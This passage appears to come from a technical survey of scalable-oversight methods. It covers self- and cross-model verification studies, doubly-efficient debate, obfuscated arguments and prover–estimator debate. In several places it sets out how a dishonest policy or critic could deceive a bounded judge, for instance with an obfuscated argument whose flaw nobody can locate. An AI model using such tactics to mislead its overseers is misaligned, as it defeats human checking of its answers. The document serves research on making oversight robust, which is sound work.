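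Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, school mathematics and general knowledge. They measured "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose 60 per cent of a policy's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of these and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 77 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 percentage points.

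The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Further training in reasoning made the Qwen models much better at solving problems, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-checking.

Lu and colleagues suggest an explanation. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models checked their work unprompted in 96 and 73 per cent of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. A policy that checks its answers before submitting them has already removed many of the flaws that a copy of it would find, so the remaining flaws are disproportionately ones that the copy would also miss. A second check by the same model can then add little, even if the model is good at checking.

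### A critic with different training

A critic with different training may know things the policy doesn't, so it can catch honest mistakes that a copy of the policy would share. Using such a critic gives up the first premise to compensate for the failure of the second. But the new critic may lack some of the policy's knowledge. In Song's experiments, reviewers from other developers produced 1,995 reports that matched no planted error. A keyword search classified 136 of these as wrongly treating existing features or tools as nonexistent, but nobody checked the classification.

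Song reused the 150 planted errors to compare two reviews by the same model with one review from each of two models. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material and inserted the errors, and GPT-5.4 was the strongest outside reviewer.

| Reviewers | Material | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, twice | All 30 items | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | All 30 items | 85 of 150 (57%) |
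| GPT-5.4, twice | 29 items | 76 of 145 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | The same 29 items | 82 of 145 (57%) |

The mixed pair did significantly better than two reviews by Claude, but not significantly better than two by GPT-5.4. Some or all of the advantage may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude rather than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker reviewer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude also had a higher F1 score on its own code than any outside reviewer, while the outside reviewers did better on documentation.

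Even Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss the same errors. In the runs that made up the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, and both missed the other 65 (43 per cent). If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96.

These results warrant caution. A program matched the reports to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's successes. Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the model's original output. Claude also inserted the errors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how often a copy shares the policy's misconceptions. The studies by Jin and by Lu and their colleagues are better evidence on that point, because their models judged errors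 that models had actually made.

### More computing power and tools

Giving the critic more computing power than the policy helps if the critic could have found a flaw by searching longer. It does little to uncover secrets based on one-way functions, because the policy can make the search much harder with little extra computation. For example, doubling the length of two primes means that multiplying them takes at most about four times as much computation, but factoring the product becomes vastly harder with known methods. Extra attempts also help little if the critic shares the policy's misconception and repeats it every time.

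Using the extra computation to ask a more specific question can work better. Jin and colleagues developed a procedure called MirageCheck, which uses the same model throughout:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the policy's answer, and turns the difference between the two answers into a specific question about the image.
2. In a fresh session, it answers this question without seeing either of the original answers.
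3. It then decides which of the two answers the observation supports, and withdraws its approval if the observation doesn't support the policy's.

MirageCheck accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers on average than the best of the other methods that hid the policy's answer. In an earlier test of the idea, asking a specific question of this kind exposed 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1 per cent of its correct approvals. The models could therefore detect some relevant details that they missed when asked for a general verdict, which partly repairs the third premise. But if the model repeats its mistake in the first step, there is no difference to ask about.

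Tools can supply information that neither model has. A critic that runs the program can find a failed test the policy left out, and one that looks up a drug dose can correct an error that both models learned in training. Tools can therefore compensate for failures of the first and second premises. In the OpenSSL case, a practical test corrected a mistake that many agents shared by showing that the supposed flaw did not exist. But the agents that searched whole software projects could also run programs, and they still missed most of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. A critic has to choose what to test, and if it learned the same wrong dose as the policy, it may not look it up.

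## Are there protocols in which a bounded honest critic always wins?

Such protocols exist if the policy sets out its work in steps and the judge can check any single step. An honest critic with realistic computing power can then defeat every false claim, even if the policy has unlimited computing power. The critic must be able to redo the policy's work, but it doesn't have to search for a hidden certificate, as it would to refute a bare claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment. "Always wins" means only that a bounded critic has a winning strategy, and a trained model may still play it badly.

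### Checking delegated work

These protocols grew out of research on delegation, in which a weak computer gives a task to a stronger one and must check that the result is right. For example, the SETI@home project sent radio-telescope data to volunteers' computers, which scanned it for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could skip the work and report finding nothing. The project would gain little from its volunteers if it had to scan the data again to check each report.

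In classical interactive proofs, the prover is all-powerful. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) gives proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the computation itself would take. Theorists call such proofs doubly efficient. They remain sound against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

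The main theorem describes a computation as a circuit with $S$ gates and depth $d$, the length of the longest chain of gates in which each needs the previous one's output. The honest prover's time is polynomial in $S$. For an input of length $n$, the verifier's time is $n$ multiplied by a polynomial in $d$ and $\log S$. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only ten, because many of the additions can happen at once. The verifier saves a great deal of time on shallow computations. If every step depends on the one before, $d$ is about as large as $S$, and the theorem guarantees no saving.

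The prover can be efficient because Goldwasser and colleagues apply sum-check to one layer of the circuit at a time. The sums then range over only polynomially many gates, rather than every setting of a formula's variables.

### When the computation consults people

An AI system's task often includes steps that no formula defines, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. Theorists model these steps as queries to an oracle that stands for human judgment. The rest is ordinary computation that anyone can inspect, but the oracle returns only answers.

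Sum-check doesn't work with such an oracle. At the end of the protocol, the verifier has to evaluate a polynomial at a random point, where a variable that is normally 0 or 1 might have the value 5,318. This is simple arithmetic if the polynomial came from a formula. But nobody can rewrite a human reviewer as a polynomial, and a reviewer can't say how ambiguous a clause would be if one of its bits had a value other than 0 or 1.

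Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about what a single prover can achieve are false for some oracles, so the difficulty isn't just that the known proofs fail. A result relativises if it remains true whatever oracle everyone has access to. The theorem that two debaters can settle any PSPACE problem does relativise, because the judge only needs to put ordinary questions to the oracle. This is the main reason to add a second debater, but the theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power.

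### The three costs of a debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two ideas in doubly-efficient debate. As before, debater $A$, the policy, defends the answer "yes", and debater $B$, the critic, disputes it. A $(P_{\text{time}}, V_{\text{time}}, q)$-debate protocol has three costs:

- $P_{\text{time}}$ is the time each honest debater needs.
- $V_{\text{time}}$ is the time the judge needs.
- $q$ is the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle.

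For a debate to be doubly efficient, $P_{\text{time}}$ must be polynomial in the length of the input, and $V_{\text{time}}$ must be at most linear in that length and in the length of an oracle query. Ideally, $q$ is a constant.

The debaters can consult the oracle too. In practice, a person answers the judge's questions, while a model answers the debaters' questions by predicting what a person would say, using what it learned in training. Only the judge's questions take up people's time, so developers could train models on very long computations while asking people only $q$ questions per debate.

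### Ten halvings

Suppose a program checks whether at least 900 of 1,024 expense claims are legitimate. It goes through them in order, asks a reviewer whether each one is legitimate, and counts those that are. The true count is 899, but $A$ reports 900 because it has counted claim 700, which a reviewer would reject.

The program's state is its place in the list and the count so far. $A$ first states the count after claim 512. $B$ then says which half of the run contains an error, $A$ states the count in the middle of that half, and so on.

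| Round | Part of the run in dispute | $A$ states the count after claim | $A$'s count is | $B$ picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,024 | 512 | right | second half |
| 2 | 512 to 1,024 | 768 | one too high | first half |
| 3 | 512 to 768 | 640 | right | second half |
| 4 | 640 to 768 | 704 | one too high | first half |
| 5 | 640 to 704 | 672 | right | second half |
| 6 | 672 to 704 | 688 | right | second half |
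| 7 | 688 to 704 | 696 | right | second half |
| 8 | 696 to 704 | 700 | one too high | first half |
| 9 | 696 to 700 | 698 | right | second half |
| 10 | 698 to 700 | 699 | right | second half |

After ten rounds, only the step from 699 to 700 remains. The judge shows claim 700 to a reviewer, who rejects it. $A$'s count went up at that step when it should have stayed the same, so $B$ wins.

$A$ can choose where the false step ends up, but it can't avoid having one. In the second round, it could state the true count after claim 768, but then the count would have to rise by one too many between 768 and 1,024. Whatever middle state $A$ gives, at least one half must be wrong, because two correct halves would make the whole run correct. $B$ therefore always has a false step to find. If $A$ is honest, both halves are correct in every round, and the last step passes the judge's check whichever halves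 $B$ picks.

Honest $A$ only has to run the program once. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, $B$ reruns both halves of the disputed part in each round, which takes $1{,}024 + 512 + \dots + 2 = 2{,}046$ steps. $B$ could save about half of this work by running the program once at the start and recording the counts. The judge reads ten intermediate states and checks one step. A million claims would take twenty rounds, but the judge would still need only one human judgment.

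Theorem 5.1 in their paper states the general result. If a program decides a question in $T$ steps using $S$ units of memory, there is a debate protocol with costs

$$\big(O(T \log T),\; O(S \log T),\; O(1)\big),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times" for large inputs. The honest debater wins with certainty. The factor $\log T$ in the debaters' time comes from keeping track of the program's place in memory. The judge's time grows with $S$ because the judge reads whole states, which were tiny in the example but could be very large for a program that handles long documents.

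### Pointing to a step

A second protocol avoids this drawback and more closely resembles ordinary critique. $A$ writes out the entire run, $B$ names one step as wrong, and the judge reads only that step and whatever it depends on. In the example, $A$ would list 1,024 verdicts and counts, and $B$ would reply "claim 700".

$A$ must not be able to change the record after the objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this with cross-examination, which lets the participants question separate copies of a debater that don't communicate. With a language model, a developer can remove the earlier messages from the model's context and ask again. With cross-examination, the judge's time is $O(\ell \log T)$, where $\ell$ is the length of a question to the oracle, and no longer depends on the program's memory.

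In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that a judge checking such a record for a circuit with $s$ gates has to read only $\log_2 s + 3$ bits: $\log_2 s$ to identify the gate $B$ disputes, one for the value $A$ gave it and two for its inputs. That is 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. They prove a similar logarithmic bound for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. Their model, however, allows all-powerful debaters, so the general result limits the judge's work but not the critic's.

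### When people disagree

Reviewers don't always agree, so a more realistic oracle answers "yes" to a given question with some probability. $A$ could then cheat by shifting many probabilities slightly. Suppose reviewers would reject all 1,024 expense claims, and the program checks whether the number of legitimate claims is odd. The true number is zero, which is even. If $A$ gives each claim a 0.1 per cent chance of approval, the chance of an odd number rises from zero to about 44 per cent, although no single probability is noticeably wrong.

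Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict how sensitive the program may be. A program $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at an oracle $\mathcal O$ if, for any other oracle $\mathcal O'$,

$$\sup_x \big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal O'}(x)=1]\big| < K \sup_z \big|\Pr[\mathcal O(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal O'(z)=1]\big|.$$

If each answer's probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than $K$ times that amount. $K$ is about equal to the number of claims for the odd-or-even program, and about 1 for a program that picks one claim at random and reports the reviewer's verdict on it.

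The debate goes through the computation step by step:

1. $A$ states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. $A$ and $B$ each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so neither can control the result.
3. The bit is 1 if the result is at most the probability $A$ stated.
4. $B$ can stop the debate if it thinks $A$'s probability is wrong. The judge then asks people the question repeatedly and compares the share of "yes" answers with $A$'s figure.

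Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. $A$ excludes a study and says that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If $B$ objects, raters look at that study, and $A$ wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

An honest $A$ wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest one wins against an honest $B$ with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap. The number of questions people must answer grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the computation, so the method saves work only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$. For the odd-or-even program, $K^2$ is about a million, so showing reviewers all 1,024 claims would be less work.

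The theorem guarantees only that the number of human judgments doesn't grow with $T$, and that number can still be very large. In the published protocol, the judge takes $192\,d^2 \log 100$ samples, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. For $K = 1$, that is about 20 million human judgments. A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked with the Lean theorem prover uses different constants, and developers might accept much lower precision.

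### Proposed solutions

In the protocols so far, everyone knows in advance which program to run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to questions for which $A$ must find a solution. $A$ first states a witness $w$, such as a plan with a justification for each step. The debate is then about a program that checks $w$, partly by consulting human judgment. For the caffeine question, $A$ would write its own research plan, argue that it was sound, and then carry it out. $B$ could object to any step of the argument or the work.

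The resource requirements are essentially the same as before, but the theorem assumes that the honest debaters already have the witness $w$ and doesn't guarantee that a bounded policy can find one. If the policy fails to find a good plan, it has nothing to defend and the question remains unanswered. The critic doesn't need to find a witness, because it receives the one the policy proposed.

### What the critic must be able to do

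These results don't contradict the earlier proof that a polynomial-time critic that found every checkable flaw would imply P = NP. In that proof, the policy could assert that a program never returns 1 without showing why. In a doubly-efficient debate, it has to submit a computation that establishes the claim. If the only one it can find is to try every input, it can't finish and the claim remains unproved. If it has a short proof, the critic can search for a flaw among the $T$ written steps instead of every possible input.

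The same requirement helps against a policy with private information. The policy that made a false claim about its two secret primes would have to list the prime factors as its witness. If the list is false, the critic can show this by multiplying the numbers or testing whether they are prime, without factoring anything.

The critic needs enough computing power to go through the whole computation. Honest $A$ and honest $B$ do about the same amount of work, so a critic as capable as the policy is enough. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as making it harder to lie than to refute a lie. A much weaker critic can't carry out this strategy. If it can check only a tenth of the steps, chosen at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of finding a single false step.

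If the policy writes out the full record, developers could divide the work among many small critics. Each would check a few steps against the earlier steps on which those depend. The total work would still grow with $T$, and each critic would have to judge its steps correctly.

Knowledge may be a harder requirement than computing power. The theorems give the honest debaters access to the same oracle as the judge, so in practice a critic must predict human judgments accurately on every question that comes up. If the critic wrongly expects reviewers to approve claim 700, it won't object. The policy could put all its false steps where the critic's predictions are wrong. In the protocol for varying judgments with $K = 1$, the honest critic objects when its estimate differs from $A$'s figure by a third of a percentage point, so its estimates must be more accurate than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues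 acknowledge that this may assume too much of AI systems, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

The critic must also avoid careless mistakes. In the halving protocol, as in the prime-counting debate, it loses if it picks the wrong half even once. A critic that picks correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently in each round, gets all ten rounds right about 90 per cent of the time, and all twenty about 82 per cent. It may do better naming a step in a full record, because it then makes only one choice. But GPT-5 often failed to name the first wrong step in the competition proofs described earlier, even with the complete argument in writing.

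### Arguments that people could check in full

The theorems apply only if people could verify the answer by reading the whole record and judging every step, however long that took. Debate reduces the number of steps they have to judge, but they still can't judge a step they don't understand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that very powerful systems may be able to do polynomial-time computations with no record of feasible length that people could verify.

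For instance, a neural network might predict from a scan that a patient will develop a disease, without being able to give reasons. The network's additions and multiplications form a kind of written record, and two debaters could dispute any one of them. But this would only establish that the network produced this prediction. Establishing that the prediction is right requires an argument whose steps a doctor could assess.

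### Doing without the second debater

Because the critic's role is so demanding, Chen and colleagues ask when one prover is enough, even for a computation that consults an oracle. They cite a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that one prover is not enough in general. The odd-or-even program shows why, since a prover can change the final result by misreporting a single verdict. A critic could identify the false verdict, but without one, a verifier that checks 10 of the 1,024 verdicts at random has only a 1 per cent chance of catching it, and would have to check nearly all of them to be confident.

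Chen and colleagues therefore look for special cases. In the first, the computation is "$\varepsilon$-robust", meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle and its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of the record. The hash is short, but the prover can't feasibly find a different record with the same hash.
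3. Using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, it proves with short messages that it knows a record with this hash and that the computation accepts when it uses the answers in the record.
4. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ places in the record at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers are false, the probability that the random checks miss all of them is at most

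$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \leq e^{-2} \approx 0.14.$$

If fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are false, they can't change the result. For $\varepsilon = 1$ per cent, the verifier asks 200 questions, however many the computation asked. If at least 1 per cent of the answers are false, asking 1,000 questions reduces the chance of missing every false one to below 1 in 20,000. The protocol is secure only against polynomial-time provers, because an unlimited prover could find a second record with the same hash.

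Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle represents people, because a result that depends on a few error-prone judgments doesn't mean much. The assumption is reasonable for a survey or a majority vote, but oversight often concerns answers that a single flaw can ruin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with legal contracts, in which misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If a contract has 1,000 clauses that must all be acceptable, a prover can hide the one bad clause by falsifying one answer, and 200 random checks would find it about 20 per cent of the time.

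Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't solve the problem for the contract. If five people assess each clause, there are 5,000 answers, and the prover has to falsify only three to hide the bad clause. The result survives at most two changed answers, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.04 per cent and the verifier has to make 5,000 checks, as many as there are answers. Repetition protects against reviewers' honest mistakes, but it doesn't let a verifier find one hidden flaw with few checks. Chen and colleagues list as an open question which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

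In their second special case, the oracle $O$ is a polynomial of low degree over a finite field. The prover commits to two polynomials, $G$, which encodes the computation's oracle queries, and $F$, which encodes the answers. It then proves that the computation accepts with these queries and answers. The verifier picks a random field element $u$ and checks with a single oracle query that $F(u) = O(G(u))$. If any recorded answer is false, $F$ and $O \circ G$ are different polynomials, so they agree on only a small fraction of the field. For a computation with a million gates, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a field of at least $2^{128}$ elements, the chance that they agree at $u$ is less than $10^{-29}$.

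Here the verifier can detect even one false answer, even if the computation isn't robust. However, the oracle must answer $G(u)$, which usually isn't a question that came up in the computation, or even a meaningful question. A database can serve as this oracle, because a standard construction extends any table of values to a low-degree polynomial. But somebody the verifier trusts generally has to use every entry in the table to evaluate that polynomial at a random point. Human judgment has no such extension, so a person can't serve as this oracle.

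In both cases, the verifier needs a description of the computation the prover should carry out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when people don't know how to perform the task themselves.

### Models that prove their own answers

If a task has no steps that depend on human judgment, the theorems about single provers apply again. The self-proving models of Amit and colleagues (2024), mentioned earlier, are meant for such tasks. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can prove this by giving the verifier the equation

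$$7 \times 462 - 3 \times 1{,}071 = 21.$$

The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide the left-hand side of the equation, and therefore 21, so none can be larger.

Completeness holds only on average for these models, so a model that proves 95 per cent of its answers on one range of numbers may prove far fewer on larger numbers.

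## What if neither the policy nor the critic knows where the flaw is?

A critic may know that an answer is wrong without knowing which step of the argument for it fails, and the policy may not know either. If the critic has to name the faulty step, the policy will usually win with a false conclusion. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It differs from the case of the secret primes, where the policy knew about the flaw and the critic didn't.

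The problem arises with arguments that are too long to write out in full. In doubly-efficient debate, the policy records every step in a form people can check, and a capable critic goes through the whole record. But a model may reach its answer by shortcuts that people can't follow, and the version they can follow may be far longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) examines a way to avoid writing out the longer version. Suppose the model needs 1,000 steps, and justifying any one of them to people takes another 1,000. The full record would have a million steps. Instead, the policy could write out only its own 1,000 steps, let the critic dispute one, and justify that one, for a total of about 2,000 steps. But the critic has to know which step to dispute. If one step is false and neither model can tell which, the critic may have to go through all million steps to find the error.

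### Debates between people

Theorists already knew that a bounded debater might face an impossible search. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that people can create this problem in ordinary language. In their experiments, two people defended different answers to a physics problem in front of a judge. To qualify, judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were careful but probably couldn't solve the debated problems themselves. In each round, the debaters made claims and objected to each other's, and the debate continued on one of the disputed claims. Barnes and Christiano added rules against evasive answers and shifting definitions, but found none that stopped obfuscated arguments.

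They give examples for problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one, the dishonest debater supports the answer "It speeds up" with two subclaims that together imply it, and each of those with further subclaims. Near the top of this tree of claims, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and there seems to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

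The honest debater can only reply, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which." This reply can't be allowed to win, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The table compares two 100-step arguments, each of which needs every step to be true for its conclusion to follow.

| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| False steps | 0 | 1 |
| What the opponent says | "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which" | "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which" |
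| Chance that a randomly chosen step is true | 100% | 99% |

An honest critic who challenges one step at random finds the error 1 per cent of the time. To find it 95 per cent of the time, the critic would have to challenge 95 of the 100 steps, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

An argument's length and complexity don't show whether it is flawed either. The honest argument for the iceberg problem had more than 20 claims by the time a single branch was complete. An experienced physicist may sense that the dishonest argument approaches the problem unnaturally but be unable to justify this intuition to a judge without that experience.

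Barnes and Christiano also show how to construct obfuscated arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim $X$, pick a statement $B$ that is as likely to be true as false, and whose truth neither debater knows. Then assert both "$B$ implies $X$" and "if $B$ implies $X$, then $X$". Together, these always imply $X$. In logic, an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so when $X$ is false, the two assertions have these truth values:

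| | $B \Rightarrow X$ | $(B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$ |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ is true | False | True |
| $B$ is false | True | False |

Exactly one assertion is false, but a debater can only tell which by finding out whether $B$ is true. The dishonest debater can split each assertion again in the same way, using a new $B$ each time. Splitting a true assertion gives two true ones, and splitting a false one gives one true and one false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 assertions. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

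In a debate about physics, such artificial statements would look suspicious. Barnes and Christiano therefore advise the dishonest debater to choose subclaims that an honest debater might also make. Each subclaim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

### No factor in this interval

Take again the false claim that a 600-digit number $N$, the product of two large random primes, is prime. Fermat's test shows both models that the claim is false, but neither can find the factors. The policy argues that $N$ has no factor between 2 and $\sqrt N$. It divides this range into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The critic picks an interval, the policy divides it into ten more, and so on until only one number is left, which the judge can test by dividing $N$ by it.

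The range contains exactly one factor, so one of the ten claims in the first round is false. A critic that could always pick the false claim would narrow the factor's location tenfold each round and factor $N$ in about 300 rounds. A critic that guesses has about a one in $10^{300}$ chance of picking correctly every time. After one wrong choice, all the policy's remaining claims are true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could present a proof that the primality test works and explain to the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding factors. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that it is correct, whereas failing to find a factor is little evidence that none exists. In the physics debates, there was no such obvious difference between the arguments in how easily a flaw could be found.

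Researchers had hoped that debate could settle questions even if people would otherwise need to read an exponentially long argument. They concluded that with bounded debaters, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify. In complexity theory, the corresponding class is MA, in which a prover sends one proof of polynomial length and the verifier checks it using randomness. Theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

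### Prover–estimator debate

Prover–estimator debate no longer requires the critic to name the faulty step. The critic instead estimates how likely each step is to be true, and the policy has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the policy the prover and the critic the estimator. A debate proceeds as follows:

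1. The policy answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic states the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. The policy says whether the critic's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities provisionally settles which subclaims are true, and a fixed rule determines whether the claim would then hold. If the result differs from the critic's earlier estimate in the direction the policy named, the policy gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the policy loses it.
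5. The policy picks one subclaim to pursue, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true. The policy gains or loses the difference between this verdict and the critic's estimate, depending on whether it named the right direction.

The critic loses whatever the policy gains during these rounds. The policy also receives a small starting reward if its answer matches a random draw from the critic's first estimate. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round.

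Consider again the false argument with 99 true steps and one false one. The critic estimates that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one step is false, and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. It therefore gives each step a 0.99 probability of being true. The policy has to pick a step and say whether 0.99 is too high or too low. If it says "too low", it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false, so on average it gains

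$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" also gains the policy nothing on average. The critic doesn't know where the error is, but it has still prevented the policy from profiting. If the policy knew where the error was, it could pick the false step, say "too high" and gain 0.99. The method therefore requires the critic to know roughly what the policy knows, which equal ability alone doesn't guarantee.

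### What stability requires

A dishonest critic can assign the same probabilities to a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the critic falsely estimates that exactly one is false. The policy can pick any step, say that 0.99 is too low and gain 0.01 for certain. If the stakes grow by a factor of 4 and the argument is split only once, the starting reward is $1/4^2$, or 0.0625. The policy's average total rewards are then:

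| Steps | Critic's estimate | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true | All are true | 0.0625 |
| 100 true | One is false, location unknown | 0.01 |
| 99 true, 1 false | One is false, location unknown | 0 |

The policy receives less reward if the critic misrepresents the sound argument, so the critic does better by lying. Raising $\rho$ to 100 would make honesty the critic's better strategy again, but the starting reward would then be only 0.0001, which would provide little signal for training the policy to distinguish true answers from false ones.

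To exclude such arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. Let $z$ be the list of correct truth values for the subclaims, and let $M(z)$ be the conclusion that the rule draws from them. The argument is $\rho$-stable at this point if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every random list $z'$ in which each entry is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

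For the 100-step argument, $\rho$ must be at least 100, because a 1 per cent error at each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three additional authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

### What the theorem guarantees

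Suppose the policy can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is $\rho$-stable throughout. If the debate has $d$ rounds of splitting, the policy can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any critic, however powerful. For every policy, there is also a critic that limits the policy's average reward over all questions to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the policy's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

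where a larger critic allows a smaller $\eta$. The policy therefore loses reward on average by answering falsely. This limit applies even to unstable arguments, so without stability the protocol may reject good answers, but it still doesn't reward bad ones on average.

The critic's size grows in proportion to $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, among other factors, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each split must produce only a few subclaims.

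The proof constructs the critic by starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them wherever the policy could tell them from the truth. Each correction depends on the true answers, which nobody can feasibly compute. The proof thus shows that a suitable critic of limited size exists, but developers can't build it this way and would have to hope that training finds one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the result for training as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the policy commits to a strategy first, knowing that the critic will choose the best reply to it. At every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the policy answers more than a share $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly, or over 95 per cent for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This requires that the conditions on stability and on the policy's knowledge each fail on at most a share $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the questions,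 which is one in 25,600 with the same $\varepsilon$, $\rho = 4$ and three rounds. To approximate such an equilibrium in practice, they recommend updating the critic several times for every update to the policy.

### Choosing a step at random

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The critic doesn't have to estimate any probabilities of truth. It only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims:

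1. The policy breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the claim doesn't follow from these answers by the agreed rule, the policy loses.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit $\rho$, the policy loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
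4. After $d$ rounds, the judge checks the policy's answer to the one remaining subclaim.

Li and colleagues give the example of a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the policy says that 66 of them do. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of these 66 must be false claims, since 50 true ones would be enough. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a false one, or about 26 per cent. For large numbers of papers, the same calculation gives

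$$\frac{2/3 - 1/2}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If the policy claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single false claim can create the majority. A random check may have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it, and the critic would need to check all 50 papers to be sure. The limit on sensitivity lets the critic reject this argument without checking any of them.

For other rules, the critic has to calculate the probabilities. Call a set of subclaims a "block" if reversing the policy's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. The critic gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$ so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1, while keeping the total weight as small as possible. This minimum total is called the fractional block sensitivity:

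$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every block } B.$$

The critic then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the policy's conclusion is false, the subclaims it answered falsely form a block, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. Their weights sum to at least 1, and all the weights together sum to at most $\rho$, so the critic picks one of the false subclaims with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the majority example, each of the 66 papers has weight 1/17, so the sensitivity is just under 4. For 50 papers out of 99, each has weight 1, so the sensitivity is 50. Li and colleagues show that the sensitivity equals the smallest $\rho$ for which the argument is stable.

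The critic has to pick a false subclaim in every round, so a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64. Repeating the debate about 190 times gives a 95 per cent chance of exposing it:

$$1 - \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^{190} \approx 0.95.$$

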